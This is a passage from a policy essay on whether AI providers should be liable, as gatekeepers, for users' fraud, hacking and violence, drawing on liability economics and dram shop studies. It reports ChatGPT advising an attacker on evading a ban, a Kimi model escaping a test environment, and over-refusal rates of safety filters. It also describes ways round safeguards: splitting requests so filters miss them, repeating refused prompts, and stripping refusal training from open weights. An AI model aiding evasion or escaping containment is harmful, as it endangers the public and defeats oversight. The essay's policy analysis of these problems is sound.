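| Strict liability, no screen available | $560 | 0 | 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict liability with the $5 screen | about $71 | 90 | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| Negligence with the $5 screen | about $65.50 | 90 | 1 | $500 | $0 |

In *Platform Liability Rules*, the economists Hua and Spier model online platforms and find that negligence and strict liability both lead platforms to take efficient precautions. But the rules can differ in how many consumers take part. When consumers pay for the service and the victims are bystanders, more consumers take part under negligence. When the service is free, participation is the same under both rules if the victims are bystanders, but higher under strict liability if the victims are the consumers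 themselves.

Negligence also avoids Hamdani's problem when no good screen exists. A provider that can't reasonably do anything about wrongdoers isn't liable for them, so its price stays at $60 and it keeps its honest customers, but the victims bear the whole $5,000.

Strict liability does better than negligence when screening technology is improving. If someone invented a screen that cost $6 per applicant and caught all ten wrongdoers, a provider under strict liability would adopt it, because the provider's price would fall from $71 to about $67. Under negligence the new screen would raise the price from $65.50 to about $67, so the provider would keep the old one until a court decided that reasonable care required something better, which could take years.

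Spier and Van Loo add that strict liability is simpler to apply because the court doesn't have to decide whether a company's precautions were reasonable. That is difficult for a judge who isn't a specialist, especially when the technology changes quickly. Strict liability would probably bring more lawsuits, though each one should be shorter. Spier and Van Loo can see a case for it where a platform is a channel for something like child pornography and reasonable precautions wouldn't prevent the harm. Where reasonable care does prevent the harm, they think a rule based on fault could be enough.

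Huang argues that competition between gatekeepers is another reason to prefer negligence. Once a provider has met the court's standard, it gains little by driving the remaining wrongdoers to a rival, because it isn't liable for the harm they do.

### Coffee's cap and Partnoy's percentage

Strict liability could bankrupt a gatekeeper that earns little from each client. In 2001 the law professor Partnoy proposed making auditors strictly liable for their clients' frauds, but only for part of the loss. John Coffee, another law professor, made a rival proposal after the accounting scandal at the American energy company Enron.

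Coffee's proposal, as Partnoy describes it, would cap the auditor's liability at a multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue the auditor recently received from the client. Partnoy would instead make the auditor pay a percentage of whatever the client has to pay. The law would set a minimum percentage, and the auditor and client could agree on a higher one and publish it. Investors could then see how strongly the auditor was prepared to back the accounts.

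Coffee had several objections to the percentage. He thought the liability could be ruinous, since 10 per cent of a $50 billion fall in a company's market value is $5 billion. He doubted that four large audit firms would compete to offer more than the minimum. He also expected managers to prefer an auditor with little at stake, who would be easier to talk into risky accounting. Partnoy accepts that the last point is serious, and it is the main reason his proposal has a minimum.

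Partnoy replies that companies almost never pay damages close to the fall in their market value. Settlements in American securities cases then averaged roughly $15 million to $25 million. Ten times the average audit fee of $1.3 million is $13 million, so Coffee's cap wouldn't necessarily save auditors much overall.

But the two rules would distribute liability very differently. Under Coffee's cap, an auditor that earns a small fee from a company with an enormous fraud pays very little of the loss, whereas under Partnoy's percentage its liability grows with the damages. Partnoy also makes the good point that the cap makes it harder to charge suspicious clients more, because a higher fee would increase what the auditor might have to pay. He is less convincing when he complains that an auditor would owe the same multiple of its revenue for a $100 fraud as for a $100 million one, because if the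 multiple is a cap, the auditor owes at most $100 for the $100 fraud.

Neither rule fits a cheap consumer service very well. A fraudster with a $20 monthly subscription pays $240 a year, so a cap of ten times revenue would limit the provider's liability to $2,400, however many people he defrauds. Partnoy's percentage is based on the damages the client pays, and a judgment-proof fraudster pays none. For such clients, the percentage would have to be based on the harm.

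The percentage can also be too low to make a provider screen. If the provider with the $5 screen is liable for 20 per cent of the harm, its price is about $66.60 with screening and $70 without, so it screens. If it is liable for 5 per cent, its price is about $65.80 with screening and $62.50 without, so it does better to serve everybody and treat the damages as a business expense. Screening becomes the better choice at about 12 per cent.

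When victims don't sue, a provider has less reason to screen, just as it does when it is liable for only a small percentage of the harm. If only one fraud in ten leads to a successful claim, a provider that is legally liable for all of the harm expects to pay for a tenth of it, and it won't screen. Spier and Van Loo would therefore sometimes award more than the victim's loss, particularly where a lack of evidence or the cost of a lawsuit stops people from suing.

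### What Hua and Spier's model adds

A platform can keep wrongdoers out by charging a price that they won't pay or by screening them. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) works out when each method is effective and how much of the harm the platform should pay for. In its model, a platform connects firms with users and charges the firms. Some firms are more likely than others to harm users, and the platform can't tell which without an audit. The courts may be able to make a harmful firm pay for some of the harm.

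The key quantity is the amount of damages at which harmful and safer firms value the platform equally. Hua and Spier write it as

ŵ = (αb − αg) / (θb − θg)

where αb and αg are what a harmful firm and a safer firm gain from the platform, and θb and θg are their chances of causing harm. Below ŵ, harmful firms value the platform more than safer ones do, so any price that keeps them out keeps the safer firms out too. Above ŵ, the harmful firms are the first to leave when the price rises.

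To put some numbers on this, let 90 harmless firms gain $100 each from the platform. Another ten firms gain $300 each and are certain to do $500 of harm each. Then ŵ is $200, and there are three possibilities:

- **The harmful firms can pay $250 each.** The platform is then worth only $50 to them. The platform does best by charging $100, which keeps them out, so there is no need to make it liable.
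- **They can pay $205 each.** The platform is worth $95 to them. It could charge $100 and earn $9,000 from the harmless firms, or charge $95 and earn $9,500 from everybody. Without liability, it lowers the price and lets them in. Liability of a little over $50 for each harmful firm is enough to reverse that choice.
- **They can pay nothing.** Price is now useless as a filter, and only screening can keep them out. Without liability the platform has no reason to screen.

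In the last case, Hua and Spier find that the platform should pay for only part of the harm. Their formula for its share is

wp = d − ws − (1 − θg/θb)(ŵ − ws)

where d is the harm and ws is what the harmful firm pays. Here it gives $500 − $200, or $300. If the platform had to pay the full $500, it would save $400 by blocking a harmful firm, which is the $500 in damages minus the lost $100 fee. But society gains only $200, because blocking the firm prevents $500 of harm and destroys $300 of profit. The platform would therefore spend too much on screening. At $300 of liability it saves exactly $200.

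This argument for partial liability works only if the harmful firm's profit counts as a benefit to society. That assumption is reasonable for a company that sells slightly risky toys, but strange for a fraudster who steals pensioners' savings. If the fraudster's profit counts for nothing, blocking him is worth $400 to everyone else, which is exactly what the platform saves by blocking him under full liability. The model therefore supports partial liability much less strongly for fraud than for ordinary dangerous products.

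The case for liability also depends on whether the people harmed consented to the risk. On a shopping site, customers who expect dangerous products will pay less for them, which reduces what the site can earn, but bystanders have no such influence over the price. Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary, and may lead to too much checking, if customers can see how carefully the site checks its sellers and take all of the harm into account.

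Hamdani's collapse can't happen in this model, because Hua and Spier assume that a harmless firm gains more from the platform than the average harm per firm. The platform could pay for all the harm and still keep its harmless firms. In the earlier example, an honest customer gains $40 more than it costs to serve him, while the average harm is $50, so the assumption fails. Anyone applying Hua and Spier's results to a real business has to check first whether the assumption holds.

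Surprisingly, they conclude that if a screen sometimes blocks harmless firms, the platform's liability should be at least as high as it would be without those mistakes, and possibly higher. The platform loses a fee whenever it blocks a harmless firm, so it becomes reluctant to screen and needs a stronger incentive. But the platform in their model charges harmless firms all that the service is worth to them, so it bears the full cost of blocking them. A provider in a competitive market earns very little from each honest customer, so it bears almost none of that cost. For that provider, Kraakman's concern about innocent people is still a reason to limit liability.

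Other people may also benefit from what a wrongdoer does. In an example from Spier and Van Loo, a post on a platform does $40 of harm, gives readers $15 of benefit and earns the platform $30. The benefits total $45, so the post should stay up, but a platform liable for the full $40 would remove it. Spier and Van Loo would subtract the readers' benefit and set damages at $25, so the platform would keep the post. If the platform earned only $10 from the post, the same damages would rightly lead it to remove it. However, a court would have to estimate how much the readers benefited, which is difficult. Fraud usually produces no such benefit to subtract.

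### Is it fair to make a third party pay?

One can accept the economics and still think the rule is unfair. The fraudster is an adult who decided to rob pensioners. The provider sold him the same service it sells to everyone else and didn't want him to rob anyone. On this view, people should answer for their own choices, and making the provider pay treats the fraudster like a natural hazard that the provider failed to guard against. The rule also charges honest customers for what strangers do. In the example with the screen, they pay $71 for something that would otherwise cost them $60. The law partly reflects this objection, since courts often treat another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation between a defendant and the harm.

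The usual reply is that helping is also a choice. Someone who drives a burglar to a house, knowing he plans to break in, does something wrong, and the burglar's free choice to break in doesn't make the driver any less guilty. Likewise, a gatekeeper that knowingly helps a wrongdoer is complicit and answers for its own decision to help.

This seems right, but it doesn't cover every gatekeeper. The driver knows about this particular burglary, whereas a provider may know only that about ten of its 100 customers are wrongdoers. Similarly, a shop that sells kitchen knives knows that someone will probably use one to stab somebody eventually, but that isn't enough to make the shop an accomplice. The case is stronger against a provider that sees warning signs about one customer and chooses not to investigate. American copyright law already treats a platform as knowing about infringement if it was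 aware that infringement was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. The case is also fairly strong against a provider that could have caught nine wrongdoers out of ten for $5 an applicant and decided not to.

Complicity therefore supports liability for knowing help, and arguably for carelessness, but not strict liability for a fraud that a careful provider missed. Defenders of strict liability need another argument. They could argue, for instance, that a business that profits from serving the public should also bear the losses that come with it, as employers do under vicarious liability. Coffee and Partnoy openly acknowledge this, and say that auditors under their proposals would behave more like insurers.

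When the fraudster can't pay, somebody who did nothing wrong has to bear the loss. If one fraud gets past a good screen, either a pensioner loses $500 or the provider's 91 customers, one of whom is the fraudster, pay about $5.50 each. It seems hard to justify leaving the whole loss with the pensioner.

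## Do AI providers meet the conditions for a good gatekeeper?

Accountants and lawyers usually meet their clients and have few of them, while an AI provider can have hundreds of millions of users and may know some only by an email address. But unlike any accountant, the provider has a written record of nearly everything its users asked for. How well it meets Kraakman's four conditions depends a lot on what the user is trying to do.

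### Can the law deter users directly?

There is little need to make providers pay if ordinary penalties deter users, but many of the users in providers' own reports are people whom the victim's courts can't easily reach. In February 2026, as Carrier Management reported, OpenAI described a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. Other users posed as law firms and American police to approach people who had already lost money to fraud. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used his account for a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and his own government is unlikely to prosecute him for it.

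Penalties also do little to deter people who don't expect to survive. The Tumbler Ridge attacker died by suicide after the killings, according to 정.

Chat records do help the police catch other users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. Some of the increase may come from having more users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

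So the first condition holds for a scam compound in Southeast Asia, but it mostly fails for a man who uses an account he pays for with his own credit card to forge a reference from his old employer. His victim can sue him, since he has an address, probably has some savings, and left the evidence on the provider's servers.

### Do providers already have a reason to act?

Providers have reason to avoid bad publicity, such as having their product mentioned in a murder trial, because it can drive away customers and staff and may lead to new laws. If these risks were enough to make providers careful, liability would add little.

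AI providers' contracts, however, place responsibility on users. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for their inputs and the service's outputs, including when a third party complained, and none accepted any liability for outputs. When people used xAI's assistant, Grok, to make sexual images of children, xAI's sister company X repeated that only users were responsible for what Grok produced.

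Pandit and colleagues think this is unfair to users, who can't see or control the model. That is a good objection when an innocent request produces something illegal, but not when a fraudster gets exactly the messages he asked for. The terms also can't settle what a provider owes the pensioners, who never agreed to them. At most, they could let the provider recover its losses from the user, and it would recover nothing from a judgment-proof one. The terms do show that providers would rather not bear these losses, which is a reason to doubt that they will spend heavily on preventing them.

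Several providers have nevertheless become stricter after lawsuits or scandals.

| Provider | What it changed | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2025: announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats with its characters | Families had been suing since October 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry in September 2025, and senators introduced a bill the day before the announcement |
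| xAI | January 2026: limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes | News coverage had been intense. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British regulators had opened an investigation |
| OpenAI | April 2026: published its approach to police referrals. October 2026: reported over 200 referrals in three months and announced new limits on violent content | The Tumbler Ridge attack was in February. Victims and families filed seven suits in April and 30 more in September, when British Columbia also sued |

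The lawsuits may have prompted these changes, but in each case the company was also dealing with journalists, politicians or regulators, often in the same week. OpenAI's change is especially hard to attribute to lawsuits, because the company had a threshold for going to the police before anyone sued it over Tumbler Ridge. Gizmodo describes a post in which OpenAI said that human reviewers could report imminent threats, and connects the post to news coverage of an earlier murder-suicide in Connecticut. To isolate the effect of lawsuits, we would need similar providers that got the same bad press but weren't sued, and there are too few providers for that.

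In these cases, unlike the pensioner fraud, the victims or their families also knew which product was involved. Somebody who loses their savings to a convincing email usually doesn't know whether an AI wrote it, let alone which provider's. Newspapers won't name the provider, so its reputation doesn't suffer. Kraakman's second condition seems clearly satisfied for quiet, scattered harms like this one. It is only partly satisfied for shocking harms, because providers do respond to those, though often after somebody has been hurt.

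### Can providers stop misuse?

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company tries to prevent violence. It trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or plans that would help someone commit violence. Software then scans conversations for signs of danger. Its methods include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff read what the software flags and the surrounding conversation. They can close the account, look for the user's other accounts, and try to stop the user from opening new ones. In the most serious cases, they notify the police.

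These measures work at least some of the time. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a larger set of covert operations, which suggests that those operations were already running and didn't depend on ChatGPT for planning. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts promoting a fake think tank, whose campaign had apparently reached only small audiences. The Indonesian dating scam, by contrast, had probably been finding hundreds of victims a month.

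Closing an account also doesn't keep a determined person out. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) covers an investigation that found ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban after the first one.

Providers' misuse reports don't show how reliable the providers are as gatekeepers, because the reports cover only the misuse that the provider found. A company that catches nine scams in ten and a company that catches one in a hundred could publish equally impressive reports. Police raids could help estimate how many scams a provider misses. After raiding a scam compound, police could list the AI accounts on the seized computers, and the provider could say how many of them it had already flagged. This sample would be biased, since it would cover only scammers who got caught, but it would be much better than having no estimate.

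A gatekeeper doesn't have to catch every wrongdoer. In the earlier example with 100 customers, a $5 screen had to catch only four wrongdoers in ten to be good enough. The harder problem is that a screen is least likely to catch the most careful wrongdoers.

Suppose a filter flags 90 per cent of openly dangerous conversations and 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. A fraudster who says what he is doing has a 90 per cent chance of being flagged. If he instead splits the job into ten requests that the filter can't distinguish from ordinary office work, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged, and his chance of being flagged at least once falls to about 1 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem.

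The provider can respond by looking at the whole account, as a chaperone would. This helps if the user makes all his requests from one account. If he spreads them over several accounts or companies, no single provider sees the pattern, and each account looks like it belongs to someone doing routine work.

### Where can a refused user go?

A refused user can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the provider watching. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models lag behind closed ones. For each major release, he counted the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a general index of ability to when the open-weight model's files became public. Several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

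On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was at a level that closed models had first reached 177 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Labs may have stronger unreleased models, but those make no difference to fraudsters, who can't use them.

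For fraud, the gap between open-weight models and the best models hardly matters. Chatbots from 2025 wrote the scam emails that fooled some of Reuters' older volunteers, and today's open-weight models are much more capable, so a fraudster can use one to write fake bank warnings in bulk.

The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more for hacking, where newer models can do things that older ones can't. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. The stronger of the two, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*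 finds that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, at the upper end of the range for GLM-5.2.

Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek, about $46 with GLM-5.2, which got further, and about $85 with the older Claude models used for comparison. Strict providers would therefore give a hacker a reason to switch to a model that is a few months older and may well cost less.

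A delay of a few months still has some value. Suppose a new model can find a new kind of flaw in banks' software, and only the banks' own security staff can use it for that. They then have until open-weight models catch up to fix those flaws. A gatekeeper at the frontier can provide this delay, but not much more.

#### What an open-weight developer can do

The developer of an open-weight model has one good chance to act as a gatekeeper, before it publishes the files. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the material.

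This reduction is real but small. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so the new model's gain fell from about 57 percentage points to about 48. By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 per cent, so a hacker deterred by Moonshot's caution could download that model instead. Moonshot also had its own reasons to look responsible, since K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips.

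Removing training material has the advantage of being harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. AISI notes that anyone with a model's files can often undo refusal training easily. To add knowledge the model never learned, they would have to find the material and train the model on it.

#### How much displacement is too much?

Refusals can be worthwhile even if some wrongdoers go elsewhere. In the earlier example, $500 of screening caught nine wrongdoers who would each have done $500 of harm. If all nine give up, the screening prevents $4,500 of harm. If six go elsewhere, it prevents $1,500, three times what it cost. If eight go elsewhere, it breaks even.

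Nobody knows what share of blocked users switch to another model. It is probably high for professional scammers, who will spend an afternoon setting one up, and probably lower for people acting on impulse. The Tumbler Ridge attacker reportedly kept using ChatGPT after a ban, even though many other chatbots were available.

The largest models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), which would take up about 1.5 terabytes even when heavily compressed. An ordinary computer has far less memory than that, so most people who want to use such a model have to rent it from a company, which could also act as a gatekeeper. But small models can run on a laptop without such a company, and they are good enough to write a bank warning.

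A liable provider saves the same $4,500 in damages whether the nine fraudsters give up fraud or go to a competitor, so it may pay for screening that doesn't protect the victims.

### What does detection cost?

Software can scan a conversation for very little money, which makes the fourth condition look easy. The difficulty is that dangerous conversations are rare.

Even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent conversations when dangerous ones are rare. An imaginary provider has 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its filter flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flagged conversation in a hundred is dangerous.

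In general, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous conversations that the filter flags, and f is the share of innocent ones that it flags. When p is tiny, almost everything depends on f. A filter that caught all 1,000 would hardly change the ratio.

Staff could then read everything the filter flags. At five minutes each, that would take about 8,400 hours. If an hour costs $40, the total is about $340,000, or a third of a cent per conversation and roughly $370 for each dangerous conversation found. That looks affordable, since preventing one fraud against a pensioner could easily save more than $370.

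The larger harm is to innocent people, and it depends on what the provider does next. Suppose the reviewers are very good, confirming 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and clearing 99 per cent of the innocent ones. That would leave 810 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the provider sent all of these to the police, more than half of the people it reported would have done nothing wrong.

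Some kinds of misuse are much more common than others, and a filter's flags are much more likely to be correct for the common kinds. If 100,000 of the 100 million conversations were dangerous, the same filter would catch 90,000 of them and raise about as many false alarms as before. Nearly half of its flags would then be correct, even before human review.

Looking at accounts rather than individual conversations can also help. If the 100 million conversations come from 10 million users with ten each, a provider that reviews everyone with at least one flag will review about 100,000 innocent people. If it waits for two flags, and the filter's mistakes are random, it will review about 450. A fraudster with ten openly dangerous conversations will almost certainly get at least two flags. But the mistakes won't be entirely random, because a crime novelist who is flagged for chapter one will probably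 be flagged again for chapter two. Waiting for a second flag is also a bad policy when the first flagged conversation is about an imminent attack.

#### Privacy

A false alarm about violence is quite likely to expose the private conversation of someone who is angry, frightened or ill. OpenAI reduces the intrusion by limiting what its reviewers can see and requiring them to keep it confidential, but a stranger still reads the conversation.

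Reporting a user to the police can be unlawful. 정 explains that a company in South Korea that volunteers a user's conversation to investigators may face a dispute over whether it met the privacy law's exception for urgent threats to life. If it doesn't report the conversation, people may accuse it of negligence. A liability rule that punishes only failure to report would push companies to report more.

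Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI reports too much or too little. Rijo points out that the company hasn't said how many of its 200 or so referrals led to arrests, or how many conversations it reviewed. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans. Without figures like these, a court would have trouble deciding whether a provider had taken reasonable care.

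#### Wrongful refusals

A filter can also simply block what it flags. Then nobody reads the conversation, but some people don't get help they were entitled to.

In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop people from getting help with weapons such as nerve agents. Of about 10,000 artificial prompts designed to trick its model, 86 per cent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The filters also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant, and added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model. In January 2026 Anthropic described an improved version that refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and cost far less to run.

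In the imaginary case with 100 million conversations, 0.38 per cent would be 380,000 refusals and 0.05 per cent would be 50,000. So the best filters are now somewhat better than the one in the example, at least for this subject. But nerve agents are unusually easy to filter, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make one. A filter for fraud would probably have to make many more mistakes to catch the same share of wrongdoers, because thousands of bank employees have an innocent reason to ask for a security notice.

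A wrongful refusal usually does little harm. The bank employee rewrites her request or writes the notice herself. Some people lose more, such as a security researcher who can't test her company's network while attackers use a model that doesn't refuse. The provider bears almost none of these losses.

### Which harms make providers good gatekeepers?

The case is strongest for sexual images of children and of real people who haven't consented. The request itself often reveals the harm, so the provider doesn't need to guess the user's intentions. Hash-matching finds known sexual images of children with few mistakes. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026, although it says several reports may concern the same user or image. The victims are bystanders, and X's first response to the Grok scandal suggests that at least one company wouldn't have done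 much without outside pressure. Users can get round the filters with open-weight image models, but those least able to set one up, such as teenagers who want to humiliate a classmate, may well give up.

Large-scale fraud is harder to judge. In favor of liability, the fraudsters are often abroad, victims rarely know which provider to blame, and the misuse is probably common enough for a filter to be right fairly often. But fraudsters can easily switch to other tools, and a single message proves very little. It would be unreasonable to blame a provider for writing one bank notice, but it seems much more reasonable to blame it for an account that sent two thousand of them to pensioners and then answered the replies, because that pattern is hard to explain innocently and the provider had the full record of it.

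An AI provider is a good gatekeeper against hacking while its new model can break into systems that no open-weight model can, which lasts a few months. After that, hackers can use an open-weight model instead, so the provider's refusals mostly inconvenience defenders. A sensible liability rule would take into account what else was available to the hacker when the provider helped.

Providers make poor gatekeepers against individual acts of violence. Few people who talk about violence go on to commit it, so false alarms far outnumber real ones, and an attacker with a gun doesn't need much from a chatbot. But a provider may learn of a threat. Once a trained reviewer has read a conversation and found it alarming enough to close the account, the provider has already done the work of detection, and the share of such users who go on to commit violence is far higher than one in 100,000. At that point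 there is a fairly good case for a duty to warn someone, which the provider would not satisfy by withholding the assistant's help.

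## Where has intermediary liability reduced harm?

The best evidence that liability can make a business prevent its customers' wrongdoing comes from American bars. In most US states, dram shop liability lets someone hurt by a drunk driver sue the bar that served the driver. The evidence about adults who host parties for teenagers and about gun dealers is thinner. Banks have also driven some sellers of counterfeit goods out of business, but they did so because of their contracts with the card networks, not because anyone sued them.

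### Bars and drunk drivers

A bar is usually liable if it illegally served someone who was underage or already drunk, and that person then hurt somebody. If the customer was an adult, the victim has to show that the server knew or should have known the customer was drunk, which is close to an ordinary negligence rule.

Until the early 1970s, nearly every state court rejected claims against bars for crashes caused by drunk customers. According to *Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability and the Reduction of Alcohol-Related Problems* (Holder, Wagenaar and colleagues, 1990), courts treated the drinker's actions as the only cause of the crash, even when the bar had broken the law by serving him. People make the same objection to gatekeeper liability in general. Courts increasingly dropped this reasoning as campaigns against drunk driving grew. States did so at different times, and a few never did,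 so researchers can compare states that had bar liability with states that didn't.

In 2011 Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of laws that make bars liable for harm caused by customers they serve, in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*. Nearly all the studies tracked states over several years and adjusted for other things that affect road deaths, such as the drinking age. Six measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes, and all six found fewer where bars were liable. The median fall was 6.4 per cent, with estimates from 3.7 to 11.3 per cent. About 13,000 Americans a year were dying in such crashes at the time, so 6.4 per cent is more than 800 deaths a year.

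The 11 studies agree, but they are weaker evidence than 11 independent tests would be, because most of them used the same states and overlapping years, mainly in the 1980s. If something else was reducing road deaths in the states that made bars liable, it could have biased all of them.

Ruhm (1995), in *Alcohol Policies and Highway Vehicle Fatalities*, warns that a state that passes one law against drunk driving often passes others, and often has active campaigners too, so a study that leaves these out will credit the law with their effects. Ruhm used data on 48 states from 1982 to 1988 and found that reasonable changes to the statistical model changed the estimates a lot. In the models Ruhm preferred, most alcohol regulations had little or no effect on deaths, while higher beer taxes reduced them. Bar liability may have been an exception. The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol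 Consumption*, the table of evidence behind the 2011 review, lists a 7.5 per cent fall in night-time deaths where bars were liable as a result from Ruhm's study. Ruhm's warning still applies to the other studies as well.

#### The Texas lawsuits

One study in the review avoids part of this problem by examining a sudden change in a single state, Texas. Before 1983, no court or statute there had made bars liable for their customers' crashes. In January 1983 and November 1984, families of people killed by drunk drivers filed two well-publicised suits against bars.

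Wagenaar and Holder (1991), in *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries*, tested whether crashes in Texas fell after two lawsuits against alcohol servers. They used monthly counts of single-vehicle night-time injury crashes, which often involve alcohol. They adjusted for trends in the rest of the country and for other changes in Texas law, including a new drunk-driving law, compulsory seat belts and a higher drinking age. Crashes fell by 6.5 per cent after the first suit and by another 5.3 per cent after the second. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 11 per cent.

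The falls came when the families filed their suits, three or four years before the appeal courts ruled on them. Holder and colleagues think publicity explains the timing. They found no newspaper coverage of the subject in Texas before 1983, when the state's drinks trade paper ran large headlines about the suits. So bar owners seem to have reacted to the risk of being sued before they knew whether they would lose.

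Publicity makes the result harder to interpret, though, because some drinkers may have driven home more carefully after reading about a fatal crash, regardless of what their bar did. If publicity were the whole explanation, the effect should have faded with the news coverage. Holder and colleagues found that a permanent fall matched the data better than a temporary one. But the Community Guide describes the same effect as a sudden one that decayed, followed by a permanent one that developed gradually. It is therefore unclear how much of the initial fall lasted.

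Holder and colleagues also tried to study North Carolina, where courts made bars liable at about the same time. Crashes seemed to fall there as well, but the state brought in a major drunk-driving law within months of the court decisions, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two.

#### What the bars did differently

Holder and colleagues studied how bars responded to liability. They scored every state on how exposed its bars were to lawsuits, with help from a panel of seven legal experts. They then used a trade magazine's survey to compare bars and restaurants in high-scoring and low-scoring states.

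| What the businesses reported | High-liability states | Low-liability states |
|---|---|---|
| Refused drunk customers more than once or twice a month | 50% | 34% |
| Offered cheap drinks, such as happy hours | 9% | 30% |
| Had liability insurance | 49% | 35% |
| Served large drinks | 78% | 78% |

Businesses in the two groups were about equally likely to train their staff and to check customers' ages. They differed mainly in refusals of service and cheap drinks. Massachusetts, one of the high-liability states, bans happy hours, but the difference in cheap drinks was still significant with that state excluded.

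This survey is much weaker evidence than the crash figures. Only 11.7 per cent of the 7,200 businesses contacted replied, and an owner who worries about lawsuits has a reason to say that he turns drunks away. But the answers are plausible, because a bar can easily refuse a drink or end happy hour. The server sees the customer, often knows how much he has had, and can stop serving him at once, though Rammohan and colleagues note that the signs of drunkenness can be hard to spot.

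Insurance could weaken a bar owner's incentive to be careful, since the insurer pays the victim. Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence either way. According to Holder and colleagues, insurers usually lacked the data to charge careful bars less than careless ones, although a few had started offering discounts for trained staff.

#### Did drunk customers go elsewhere?

A customer refused a drink can go to another bar or buy a bottle to take home. Rammohan and colleagues looked for evidence on how often this happens and found none.

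But the crash studies partly answer the question. They count deaths across a whole state, including those caused by people who left a careful bar and got drunk at a careless one. If every refused customer had done that and driven home, the total wouldn't have fallen. The 6.4 per cent fall is therefore net of any displacement. A study of only the bars that became stricter could easily have found a larger effect that didn't protect anybody.

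There is also suggestive evidence from New Mexico, where the state stepped up its enforcement of the ban on serving drunk people. *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018) used survey data on people who had at least one recent bout of heavy drinking. Among those who drank in places such as bars, the share who had eight or more drinks fell from 42.1 per cent in 2004–2005 to 22.6 per cent in 2007–2008. The share barely changed among those who drank in places such as homes, though it should have risen if the heaviest drinkers had all moved there from bars. This was enforcement by the state rather than liability, but being refused a drink probably affects a customer the same way in either case.

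Liability doesn't seem to have made people drink much less overall. The two studies in the review that measured binge drinking found only small decreases, which could have been due to chance. One of them, by Stout and colleagues, did find less drunk driving.

Stout and colleagues also found that it matters who can sue. Some states let an adult who gets drunk and hurts himself sue the bar. According to the Community Guide's summary, allowing these suits made heavy drinking and drunk driving more likely. Perhaps drinkers take less care when somebody else may have to pay for their injuries. The finding is some evidence for treating harm to other people separately from harm to the customer.

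#### Police enforcement and later studies

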